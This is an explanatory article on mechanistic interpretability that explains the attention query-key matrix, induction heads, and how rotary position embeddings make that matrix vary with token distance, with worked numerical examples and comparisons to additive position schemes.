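# Rotary position embeddings and the query-key matrix in mechanistic interpretability

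## Attention heads, the query-key matrix and rotary embeddings

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation a neural network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer moves information between the words of a text through attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier word and passes on a weighted mix of information from those words' vectors. In the simplest transformers, one matrix computed from a head's weights describes how strongly any word attends to any other, and researchers study that matrix to learn what the head does. Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention also depend on the distance between two words, so a single matrix is no longer enough to describe it.

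### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector of fixed length, d_model. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that vocabulary entry. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Some directions in the vector space represent recognisable properties of the text, such as being a first name or coming after the word "Aunt", and researchers call these directions features.

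An attention head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each with d_head rows and d_model columns. They map the residual vector x_i at position i to a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, which have far fewer dimensions than x_i. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of q_i with the key k_j of each candidate token j. This dot product, usually divided by √d_head, is the attention score s_ij. It is large when the query and key point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions.

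The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(s_ij′)

Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three scores does not change the weights, which depend only on the differences between the scores for one query. A causal mask limits the sum to positions up to and including i. Without it, a model could use the tokens it is being trained to predict.

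The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. The head "attends to" tokens that get a large weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that queries and keys determine where a head attends, independently of the product W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what information the head copies from there.

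### One matrix for the comparison

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

s_ij = q_iᵀ k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. (Elhage and colleagues drop the constant √d_head, which rescales every entry alike.) This is the query-key matrix, which the literature also calls the QK circuit. It has d_model rows and d_model columns and turns any two residual vectors into a score, with no further mention of queries or keys.

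Losing the queries and keys is an advantage, because their individual coordinates have no meaning of their own in a plain head. Multiplying W_K by any invertible matrix and W_Q by the inverse transpose of that matrix changes the queries and keys but leaves W_QK and every score the same.

Most of the models in the 2021 paper had 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, so the residual stream had 768 dimensions. W_QK in these models has 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two matrices with 98,304 entries in total, and its rank is at most 64. This means that at most 64 independent directions of the query token's residual vector affect the score, and the same is true of the key token's.

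Elhage and colleagues call running a model this way "horribly inefficient", but computing W_QK explicitly from the weights lets one inspect it without feeding the model any text. W_QK covers every pair of vectors that the head could receive, whereas a recorded attention pattern only shows what the head did on one paragraph. The formula differs slightly from real models because most transformers normalise the residual vector before each layer. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of that step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scaling factor per token that W_QK does not contain.

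### Reading the matrix

For a head in the first layer, the residual vector is just the token's embedding. Let W_E be the matrix with one embedding per column. Then W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, and each cell gives the score between one query token and one key token. Elhage and colleagues found heads whose tables give a high score to the query token "R" and the key token " Ralph", with a leading space. This happens because the tokenizer treats " Ralph" in mid-sentence as one token but splits "Ralph" after an opening quotation mark into "R" and "alph". A head that attends from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" can raise the probability of "alph".

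With about 50,000 vocabulary entries, the table has some 2.5 billion cells, so researchers usually search for the largest ones. They can only compare cells within a row, because adding a constant to all the scores of one query doesn't change the softmax output. A high number in the row for "R" is therefore not comparable with a high number in the row for "the". Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

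A singular value decomposition makes the matrix more compact. It rewrites W_QK as a sum of at most d_head terms, so that the score becomes

s_ij = Σ_r σ_r (u_r · x_i)(v_r · x_j)

Each term matches one direction u_r on the query side with one direction v_r on the key side, and σ_r is the strength of the match. The two directions don't have to be similar. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". In the heads they examined, a query-side feature for "Mary" interacted with a key-side feature for "token after Mary". Independently, a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the query side interacted with the same feature on the key side. The cross terms between these two pairs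 were weak, so the interaction has rank at least 2.

Kamath and colleagues started from known features instead of computing singular vectors. Singular vectors on the same side are always at right angles to one another, but features need not be, so a singular vector can blend several features and may be hard to name.

Eigenvalues have a narrower use, which is to test whether a head matches tokens with similar tokens. If W_QK v = λv for some real vector v and a positive number λ, then vᵀ W_QK v is also positive, so a token whose residual vector lies along v gives a positive attention score to other such tokens. If λ is negative, the score is negative. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so having many more positive than negative ones is evidence of matching. The calculation takes little compute even for the full token table, because AB and BA share their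 nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64 × 64 matrix can replace the 50,000 × 50,000 one.

Positive eigenvalues are evidence that vectors get positive scores with themselves, but they don't guarantee it. The matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue, yet the vector (1, 1) gets a score of −8 with itself. Elhage and colleagues give the same warning about their eigenvalue test for copying in W_OV, which can also mislead when eigenvectors are not at right angles.

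### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The best-known result of this kind of analysis concerns two heads that work in sequence. A previous-token head mostly attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences absent from the training data.

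The puzzle is how the second "cat" can pick out "sat", a token with which it has nothing in common. The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, supplies the link. At "sat" it attends to "cat" and writes a transformed copy of that token's embedding into the residual stream. If e_j is the embedding of token j and W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head, then the residual vector at position j now includes the term W_OV^prev e_{j−1}. The induction head's score for position j therefore includes

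e_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV^prev) e_{j−1}

If the matrix in brackets gives pairs of identical tokens a high score, this term is large whenever the token before j is the same as the token at i. The induction head then attends to j, and its own W_OV copies the token there.

Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of this combined path, from token to token, and found them overwhelmingly positive in every induction head of their two-layer model. They had first noticed these heads because W_QK overlapped strongly with what the previous-token head wrote. A large overlap does not make the eigenvalues positive, so the eigenvalues were a separate test that could have failed.

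They measured the overlap by dividing the size of the product W_QK W_OV^prev by the sizes of its two factors, then subtracting the value expected for random matrices. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high score means that the later head reads from the part of the residual stream to which the earlier head writes. Their published diagram of these scores contained an error, which they traced to a bug in their own software. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

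Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In his two-layer models, the previous-token head copied token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's W_QK mapped it back to the ordinary token embedding. He also tested idealised replacements for the heads' attention scores. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

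So the two-head account is broadly right but incomplete. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a larger gap in another small model. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing the internal activity that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. An initial hypothesis close to the account above explained 35% of the loss, and a somewhat more general one explained 89%. The induction heads in that model also received information along other paths, which a product of W_QK with a single earlier head leaves out.

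In large models the weights are harder still to follow, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They give a model a random sequence of tokens twice and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small share of the induction heads found by behaviour in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, close to chance.

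### Rotary position embeddings

The expression x_iᵀ W_QK x_j depends on the positions i and j only through the information in the two vectors. In the first layer, if the vectors were token embeddings alone, a head would give "cat" the same score whether it was one token back or a hundred, so a previous-token head could not exist there. A transformer therefore needs a way to encode position. The original design added a position vector, built from sines and cosines, to each token's embedding.

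Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed to rotate the queries and keys instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs. Each pair (a, b) spans a plane, and at position m RoPE turns it by the angle mθ:

(a, b) → (a cos mθ − b sin mθ, a sin mθ + b cos mθ)

A vector of d coordinates has d/2 such rotary planes, and each plane has its own frequency θ, in radians per token. For plane number i the formula is

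θ_i = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d)

where d, in a model with several heads, is the head dimension d_head. The frequencies are fixed in advance and fall by a constant factor from one plane to the next. For a head with 64 dimensions they cover a very wide range:

| Rotary plane | Frequency θ (radians per token) | Tokens per full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | about 63 |
| 17 | 0.01 | about 628 |
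| 25 | 0.001 | about 6,283 |
| 32 | 0.00013 | about 47,000 |

The planes rotate more slowly further down the table. From one token to the next, the first plane rotates by 57 degrees and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree.

Rotation changes the direction of a query or key but not its length. It also acts on each plane separately, so the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key is a sum of contributions, one from each plane, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) emphasises. RoPE does not rotate the values, so distance can change how much weight a head gives to a token, but not the vector W_OV x_j that the head carries over from it.

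EleutherAI, the open research group whose 2021 blog post introduced RoPE to many English-speaking researchers, contrasts it with the older sine-and-cosine scheme. The older scheme adds a number to each coordinate separately, once, at the input. RoPE instead multiplies and mixes pairs of coordinates when it rotates the queries and keys in every layer. Because this rotation comes after W_Q and W_K, RoPE adds no positional information to the residual stream.

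Anyone who works with the weights has to know which coordinates form a pair. Su and colleagues pair adjacent coordinates, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Other implementations split the vector into halves and pair each coordinate in the first half with the corresponding one in the second, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. EleutherAI's post includes code for both. The two layouts are equivalent up to a reordering of the rows of W_Q and W_K, but applying the wrong one to a trained model rotates the wrong coordinates together and produces wrong attention scores.

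RoPE spread because it worked well and added little computing time. In EleutherAI's tests on models of more than a billion parameters, it reached a validation loss of 2.173, against 2.240 with learned position vectors and 2.223 with the relative scheme of Google's T5 model, and it took 1 to 3% more computing time. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Elhage and colleagues used a different position scheme in their own models and mention rotary attention's "distorted QK matrices" only in passing. The matrices are distorted because the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so the matrix that links two residual vectors varies with the distance between their tokens.

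## Why a rotary head has a different query-key matrix at each distance

Let R(m) be the matrix by which RoPE rotates a query or key at position m. It has d_head rows and columns, with a 2 × 2 block on the diagonal for each rotary plane and zeros everywhere else. Leaving aside the constant √d_head, a query token at position i and a key token at position j get the score

s_ij = (R(i) W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R(j) W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i)ᵀ R(j) W_K x_j

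Kamath and colleagues note in a footnote that rotary embeddings make the head's linear maps depend on position. In the formula, R(i) W_Q replaces W_Q and R(j) W_K replaces W_K. If the score depended on i and j separately, a head would have a different query-key matrix for every pair of positions.

Two properties of rotations prevent that. The transpose of a rotation turns by the same angle in the opposite direction, and two rotations in a row amount to one rotation by the sum of their angles. R(i)ᵀ R(j) therefore turns plane t by jθ_t − iθ_t, which contains the positions only through their difference. Write τ = i − j for the offset, so that τ = 1 means the previous token, and R_τ for the combined rotation, which turns plane t by −τθ_t. The score becomes

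s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK(τ) x_j

and W_QK(τ) = W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K is the query-key matrix at offset τ.

In a plane with θ = 1, RoPE rotates a query at position 1,000 by 1,000 radians and a key at position 999 by 999 radians. At positions 5 and 4, the angles are 5 and 4 radians. In both cases the query is rotated one radian more than the key, so the same two residual vectors get the same score. *RoVE* (2026) calls this property shift-equivariance. The model as a whole can still depend on absolute position, because earlier layers can add information about position to x_i and x_j, and W_QK(τ) acts on that information as it does on any other content.

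EleutherAI's derivation runs in the opposite direction, from the requirement that the dot product depend only on content and relative position to the conclusion that the angle must grow by the same amount with every token. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves a more general version. Suppose that moving the key back by d tokens and then by e more always has the same effect as moving it back by d + e. Then the effect of moving it back by d tokens is the d-th power of one fixed operator, which for RoPE is the rotation for a single token. RoPE still uses what O'Desky calls "distinct bilinear forms at different distances". A bilinear form is a function of two vectors, such as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, that is linear in each.

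Some models also rescale each query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. The scaling factors depend on the two tokens' content, so no fixed matrix gives the exact score even at a single offset.

### One plane, worked through

A single plane is enough to show what the rotation does to a head. For a query (q₁, q₂) and a key (k₁, k₂), multiplying out qᵀ R_τ k gives

s(τ) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos τθ + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin τθ

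The first bracket is the ordinary dot product. The second is positive when the key lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the query, and negative when it lies less than half a turn clockwise.

Take θ = 1, the query (1, 0) and the key (0.54, 0.84). Both vectors have length one, and the key points one radian anticlockwise from the query. Suppose every token in the context has this same key, so that only distance can make a difference. The score is 0.54 cos τ + 0.84 sin τ, which equals cos(τ − 1):

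| Offset τ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with rotation | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 |
| Score from the static matrix | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These numbers come from applying the formula to invented vectors, not from measuring a trained head. With rotation, the previous token gets the highest score, because its key starts one radian away from the query and one token of distance rotates it back by exactly that angle. Softmax over these four scores gives the previous token a weight of only 0.40, but if W_Q were ten times larger, the weight would be 0.98. The example is a small previous-token head, although its static matrix, W_QK(0), gives every token the same score.

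With θ = 0.01 and the key (1, 0), which points the same way as the query, the score is cos(0.01τ). It is 0.99995 at τ = 1, 0.995 at τ = 10 and 0.54 at τ = 100. The static matrix gives 1 at every distance in this plane, which is almost exactly right for nearby tokens but much too high for tokens a hundred places back.

In both cases, the plane contributes |q||k| cos(τθ − φ), where φ is the angle from the query to the key. *LLM Biases* (2026) also reduces each plane's contribution to a cosine with its own amplitude and phase. For φ between 0 and 2π, the score first peaks at τ = φ/θ, so the learned weights set the preferred distance, which need not be zero, through the angle between query and key. The score for a particular query and key need not decay with distance, although Su and colleagues list a decay of inter-token dependency with distance among RoPE's properties. In the fast-plane example,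 the score rises from τ = 0 to τ = 1. *LLM Biases* likewise concludes that RoPE can give a head a positional bias that need not favour recent or early tokens.

*Momentum Attention* (2026) describes the coupling between position and content as multiplicative, meaning that position modulates the similarity of content instead of adding a separate amount to the score. If the key in the fast plane were (0.54, 0.84) for punctuation marks and (0, 0) for all other tokens, the head would give a bonus to a punctuation mark one token back but none to an ordinary word in the same place. So a rotary head's score can't in general be split into one part for what a token is and another for how far away it is.

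### Signs, transposes and units

Papers write this matrix in several ways, and mixing them up can reverse a head's apparent preference. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, where τ is the query's position minus the key's. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, labels the same rotation by the key's position minus the query's, so the previous token is at −1. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, also puts the previous token at −1. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the rotation to the query instead of the key, which changes the rotation's direction but not the score.

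The order of the two tokens varies too. O'Desky writes the key first, so his matrix is the transpose, KᵀQ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) writes W_Q and W_K with one row per residual-stream coordinate, so its "position-dependent attention matrix" is W_Q R W_Kᵀ. This matrix plays the same role as W_QK(τ), with the transposes in different places.

The units of θ can also differ between papers. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the angle as 2π(m − n)θ, so its θ is measured in full turns per token instead of radians per token.

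Getting the sign of the distance τ wrong affects only the sine term, since cos τθ is the same for τ and −τ and sin τθ is not. *Momentum Attention* multiplies its sine by q₁k₂ − q₂k₁ and defines distance as key minus query. With the anticlockwise rotation of Su and colleagues, that coefficient is correct for query minus key. It is correct for key minus query only if the rotation runs clockwise. In the fast-plane example, a wrong sign would give the previous token cos(−2) = −0.42 instead of 1. This is in effect the score for the next token, which the causal mask blocks.

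Comparing the computed scores with the model's own reveals the error, but only at nonzero offsets, because both signs give the same result at τ = 0. Li first checked his static matrices on RoPE models against the scores between each token and itself, the only scores those matrices should reproduce. He then rebuilt the full scores from the separate planes and their frequencies, which, unlike the first check, tests the direction of rotation. The rebuilt scores matched the models' scores to about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in a coarser 16-bit format.

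### A previous-token head built by hand

A single fast-rotating plane can't make a reliable previous-token head, because its score repeats as distance increases. With θ = 1, the score at τ = 7 is cos 6 = 0.96, nearly as high as at τ = 1. Real heads have dozens of planes with different periods, and their scores can all peak at one distance without peaking together at others.

Wendler constructed such a head explicitly. The difficulty is that RoPE has only queries and keys to rotate, and those depend on content, whereas a previous-token head should work whatever the tokens are. He assumed that one component of the residual stream has the same value at every token, either because the architecture includes it or because earlier layers learned to write it. W_K reads only this constant, and every token gets the key (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 1, 0), with a 1 and a 0 in each plane. W_Q reads the same constant,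 turns the result back by one position and multiplies it by a factor α. The score is then

s(τ) = α Σ_t cos((τ − 1)θ_t)

Every cosine equals 1 at τ = 1, so a head with 64 dimensions and 32 planes gives the previous token a score of 32α. With the frequencies of Su and colleagues, the current token and the token two back each get about 30.9α, and the token three back gets about 28.3α. The margin over the two neighbours is only 1.1α, so α has to be large before softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Wendler ran the construction on sequences of 20 tokens with α set to 1, 10 and 100. He thinks real previous-token heads usually look like the α = 100 version.

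The same construction works for other distances. If W_Q rotates the constant back by s positions instead of one, all the cosines equal 1 at τ = s, so RoPE doesn't limit such heads to neighbouring tokens.

For large α, Wendler's head attends almost entirely to one token, but anyone who read only its static matrix would conclude that it spreads its attention evenly over the whole context. The query and the key depend only on the constant component, so the static matrix has rank one and gives every pair of tokens a score of 30.9α. Softmax turns these equal scores into equal weights.

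### 128 fixed matrices are enough

A context of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 offsets, and a complete description of a rotary head might seem to need as many matrices. It needs far fewer, because every rotation of a plane is a mixture of two fixed operations: leaving the plane alone and turning it by a right angle. Let J be the right-angle turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Inside plane t,

R_τ = cos(τθ_t) I − sin(τθ_t) J

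where I is the identity. Now let Q_t be the two rows of W_Q that belong to plane t and K_t the two corresponding rows of W_K. Putting the mixture into W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K and adding up the planes gives

W_QK(τ) = Σ_t [cos(τθ_t) A_t − sin(τθ_t) B_t]

with A_t = Q_tᵀ K_t and B_t = Q_tᵀ J K_t.

A_t and B_t don't depend on τ, and each has rank at most 2 because Q_t has only two rows. A head that rotates all 128 of its dimensions has 64 planes, so it needs 128 fixed matrices, however long the context is. If a model leaves some coordinates unrotated, together they add one more fixed matrix. Li combines each pair into a single complex matrix whose real part is A_t and whose imaginary part is B_t, and later deletes the imaginary parts to see what they contribute.

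In practice, a head's W_Q and W_K, together with the 64 frequencies, determine W_QK(τ) at every offset, so there is no need to store even the 128. Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501, a RoPE model in O'Desky's sample, has 5,120 residual dimensions and 128 dimensions per head. One full query-key matrix of that model has about 26 million entries, while a head's W_Q and W_K together have about 1.3 million. O'Desky also counts the trainable parameters in a hypothetical single-head layer with a separately trainable query-key matrix at each of ℓ distances. With N residual dimensions, that layer would need ℓN² parameters, while a RoPE layer needs 2N², the same as one without RoPE.

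At τ = 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so the static matrix W_QK(0) is the sum of the A_t and omits the B_t. A large B_t has no effect on a token's score with itself, but it can dominate the score at the next offset.

### Why the complete family is still hard to read

A rotary head is harder to interpret than a plain head because the methods that work on a plain head take a single query-key matrix as input, and on a rotary head the result of each method changes with the distance τ.

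The eigenvalue test for matching can give the wrong answer at nonzero offsets. Take a single plane in which W_Q and W_K are both the identity, so that query and key are the same two coordinates of the residual stream. The static matrix is then also the identity, and its eigenvalues are both 1, which the test interprets as matching tokens with similar tokens. At offset τ, however, a token with residual vector x gives an identical token the score cos(τθ)|x|². With θ = 1 and τ = 3, the score is −0.99|x|², which lowers attention to a copy three tokens back. The score is positive at τ = 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 and negative at τ = 2, 3 and 4. The singular value decomposition has the same weakness, because the singular values stay at 1 while the query and key directions it pairs rotate relative to one another as τ grows.

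Rotary embeddings also make a table of vocabulary tokens harder to use, because softmax compares scores that come from different tables. In a plain first-layer head, the row for the query "R" ranks all the tokens that might appear in the context, and softmax compares those tokens directly. In a rotary head, the row for "R" in the table at τ = 3 ranks tokens by the score each would get if it stood three places back. Only one token can stand there, so softmax compares its score with the scores of tokens at other offsets, not with the rest of the row. To find out whether a head prefers " Ralph" at forty tokens to a comma at three, one has to compare a cell from W_QK(40) with a cell from W_QK(3).

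Each A_t and B_t maps residual vectors to scores in a way that doesn't depend on distance, but the head never uses any of these scores alone. A head with 128 dimensions adds all of them together with weights that depend on τ. Reading the matrices one by one therefore doesn't show how the head behaves, because large contributions from different planes can cancel at one distance and reinforce each other at another. Bushnaq and colleagues split W_Q and W_K in a small language model into simple pieces and measured how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece. Within individual heads, some interactions changed strongly with offset while others hardly changed.

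### Three ways to get back to one matrix

Three obvious ways to replace the family with one fixed matrix are to leave out the rotation, to average over offsets, and to keep only the slow planes. The table applies each method to the two planes worked through above. "Slow planes only" here means dropping the fast plane and using the static matrix for the slow one. All the figures and the conclusions drawn from them are deduced from the formula, not measured in experiments.

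| | Fast plane: θ = 1, key (0.54, 0.84) | Slow plane: θ = 0.01, key (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True score at τ = 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| True score at τ = 3 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| True score at τ = 100 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Rotation left out | 0.54 | 1 |
| Average over τ = 0 to 99 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Slow planes only | 0 | 1 |

The most common choice is to leave the rotation out, because existing code computes W_Qᵀ W_K. This is equivalent to setting every θ to zero, which *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes is the same as having no position encoding. In one plane, the error at offset τ is at most |q||k| × 2|sin(τθ/2)|, or about |q||k|τθ for small angles. This bound reaches a tenth of |q||k| at 10 tokens when θ = 0.01, and at about 750 tokens in the slowest plane of a 64-dimensional head.

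The static matrix is therefore reliable for a head whose large query and key coordinates lie in planes that barely turn over the relevant distances, but not for any head that chooses tokens by distance. For such a head, it can miss the entire score. For example, with θ = 1 and the key (0, 1), the static score is 0, while the true score is sin τ, which is 0.84 for the previous token and 0.91 for the one before it.

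Some conclusions drawn from the matrix at distance zero also hold at other distances. O'Desky compares fourteen models with 9,512 heads in total, and he uses this matrix for the two RoPE models, which have 1,328 of those heads. He proves that the symmetric part of a head's matrix has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, given a mild condition on W_Q and W_K. Rotating the query doesn't affect that condition, so the theorem holds at every distance. His measurements of the eigenvalues' sizes aren't guaranteed to hold at other distances, because for a fully rotary head they describe the matrix with which a token scores itself.

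Averaging W_QK(τ) over a range of offsets weights every distance equally, but it erases short-range preferences and keeps long-range ones. A plane that completes many turns within the range contributes as much below zero as above it, so its average is close to zero. Over τ = 0 to 99, the fast plane averages about −0.004 with key (1, 0) and about 0.001 with the previous-token key (0.54, 0.84), so the previous-token preference disappears from the average. The slow plane keeps 0.84 of its value. The length of the range determines which planes count as slow. Over 1,000 offsets instead of 100, the slow plane's average falls from 0.84 to −0.05.

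Averages can also mislead because softmax responds to the highest scores, not the mean. A head with a very high score at one offset and low scores at all others puts nearly all its weight on that offset, though its average score can be unremarkable. An averaged matrix is a fair summary only when the head's scores change little within the chosen range, and then the static matrix is close to right as well. Averaging can still help show which content a head favours overall across a definite range of offsets, but it can't identify a head that picks out a position.

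Keeping only the slow planes makes the choice explicit. The single matrix is then the sum of A_t over planes below some cut-off frequency. This suits a head that attends to a kind of content wherever it occurs. To test how well such a head can work, Wendler generated 1,000 random token vectors, planted the same content in all of them, and built heads that matched this content using all or some of the coordinates. A head that ignored position would attend equally from the last token to the 999 before it. The head that used every coordinate did not, but attention became nearly even when he discarded the fast coordinates and kept a few slow ones. A small preference for recent tokens remained, because even the slowest plane turns a little.

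For content matching, the static matrix and the slow-plane matrix err in opposite directions. In a 64-dimensional head with W_Q = W_K, two identical tokens whose query and key have length one in each of the 32 planes have a true score of 30.9 at τ = 1 and 17.9 at τ = 100. The static matrix gives 32 at both distances. The slow-plane matrix, which keeps the half of the planes with frequencies of 0.01 and below, gives 16 at both. The static matrix is therefore more accurate for neighbouring tokens, where the fast planes add almost as much to the score as the slow ones, but less accurate at a hundred tokens, where the fast planes' contributions largely cancel. Neither matrix captures the 13-point drop in score between the two distances.

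Dropping the fast planes from a previous-token head removes what lets it single out the previous token. In Wendler's hand-built head, the previous token scores 1.1α higher than its neighbours, and almost all of that margin comes from the faster half of the planes. The sixteen slower planes supply only about 0.0001α. Which frequencies trained heads use has to be determined empirically, but a head that must distinguish one token from the next needs either planes that turn appreciably in one step or extremely large weights.

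Large models also have heads that attend at a fixed distance. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* averages attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, over long-text prompts from the LongBench benchmark. Some heads concentrate their attention at offsets of 0, 1 or 2, and others at offsets above 500. None of the three shortcuts can explain any of these heads, including the ones that attend to the current token. The static matrix gives the exact score at τ = 0, but the head concentrates there only because the scores at other offsets are lower. A matrix that is the same at every distance can't capture that difference.

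## Position schemes that keep one query-key matrix, and an analysis that rotation blocks

The main alternatives to RoPE encode position without changing the query-key matrix W_QK. They either put position in the residual vectors that W_QK compares or add a position-dependent number to the attention score afterwards. Each head therefore uses the same matrix at every distance between tokens, and researchers have used this to separate what a head does with position from what it does with content.

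### Where each scheme puts position

The oldest scheme adds a position vector to each token's embedding. In the first layer, leaving normalisation aside, the residual vector is x_i = c_i + p_i, where c_i depends only on the token and p_i only on its position. Multiplying out x_iᵀ W_QK x_j gives four terms:

s_ij = c_iᵀ W_QK c_j + c_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK c_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

The first term compares the content of the two tokens. The second adjusts a position's score depending on the current token, and the third adjusts a token's score depending on the current position. The fourth depends only on the two positions.

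The fourth term alone can produce a previous-token head. Suppose the position vectors contain a pair of coordinates (cos iθ, sin iθ), as in the original sine-and-cosine design, and W_QK turns the key's pair anticlockwise by θ. The term is then cos((τ − 1)θ), which peaks at τ = 1. A rotary plane can produce the same cosine, but here the term adds the same amount to the previous token's score whatever that token is, and one can inspect the fixed block of W_QK responsible.

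T5 and ALiBi add a number b(τ) to the score instead. T5 learns these numbers during training, while ALiBi uses a penalty proportional to distance, with a slope fixed in advance.

| Scheme | Attention score | What describes the head |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j | One matrix |
| Added position vectors | (c_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (c_j + p_j) | One matrix and the position vectors |
| T5, ALiBi | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b(τ) | One matrix and one number per offset |
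| RoPE | x_iᵀ W_QK(τ) x_j | One matrix per offset |

In the first three rows, the difference between two key tokens' scores for a given query is the same wherever in the context the two are compared. If a head with ALiBi scores "cat" two points above "mat" at a distance of three tokens, it also does so at three hundred. The eigenvalues of W_QK in an ALiBi or added-vector model also describe the head's content matching at every distance.

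Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, call the first group of schemes additive and RoPE multiplicative. In their formula for RoPE, a single factor that depends on distance multiplies all four terms. The formula is exact within one rotary plane when each pair of coordinates is written as a complex number, but it fails for a head with several planes, because the planes turn at different speeds. Take a query and key that contribute 1 in a plane with θ = 1 and −1 in a plane with θ = 0.01. Their static score is 0, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0, but the true score at τ = 1 is cos 1 − cos 0.01, or −0.46. Gu and colleagues derive the single factor by applying the mean value theorem to a sum of complex numbers, where the theorem doesn't hold. Their broader contrast doesn't depend on this step, since rotation can change which of two tokens scores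 higher as the distance grows, and adding b(τ) cannot.

### Estimating the four terms in a trained model

After the first layer, a residual vector is no longer the sum of a known content vector and a known position vector. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024, first circulated in 2023) estimated the two parts from averages. They ran 6,400 text samples through a model and recorded the residual vectors at each layer. They estimated the position part at position t as the average vector at t minus the average over all positions, and treated everything left over as content.

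In GPT-2 small, which uses added position vectors, the position parts lay close to a subspace of about 11 dimensions out of 768 and were nearly orthogonal to the average vectors of individual texts. The query-key matrices of many heads had a matching structure, with large off-diagonal entries mostly in a block of about 20 position directions. Song and Zhong suggest that the diagonal strengthens or weakens the effect of content.

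They then plotted the four terms of the score separately for heads involved in induction. Attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the position-position term. Attention to identical tokens, or to the token after an earlier copy, came from the content-content term. They concluded that induction heads match tokens rather than rely on memorised distances, which an attention pattern alone can't show.

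Averaged over layers on the same web text, the size of the position part relative to the full residual vectors was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM (which uses ALiBi), and 0.14 in Llama 2 (which uses RoPE). RoPE adds no positional information to the residual stream, so the low figure for Llama 2 doesn't mean that position matters little there. Song and Zhong published the four-term plots only for GPT-2 and BLOOM. BLOOM also needs a fifth term, ALiBi's b(τ). For Llama 2, W_QK(τ) would replace W_QK in all four terms, so even the content-content term would change with distance and the split would no longer isolate position.

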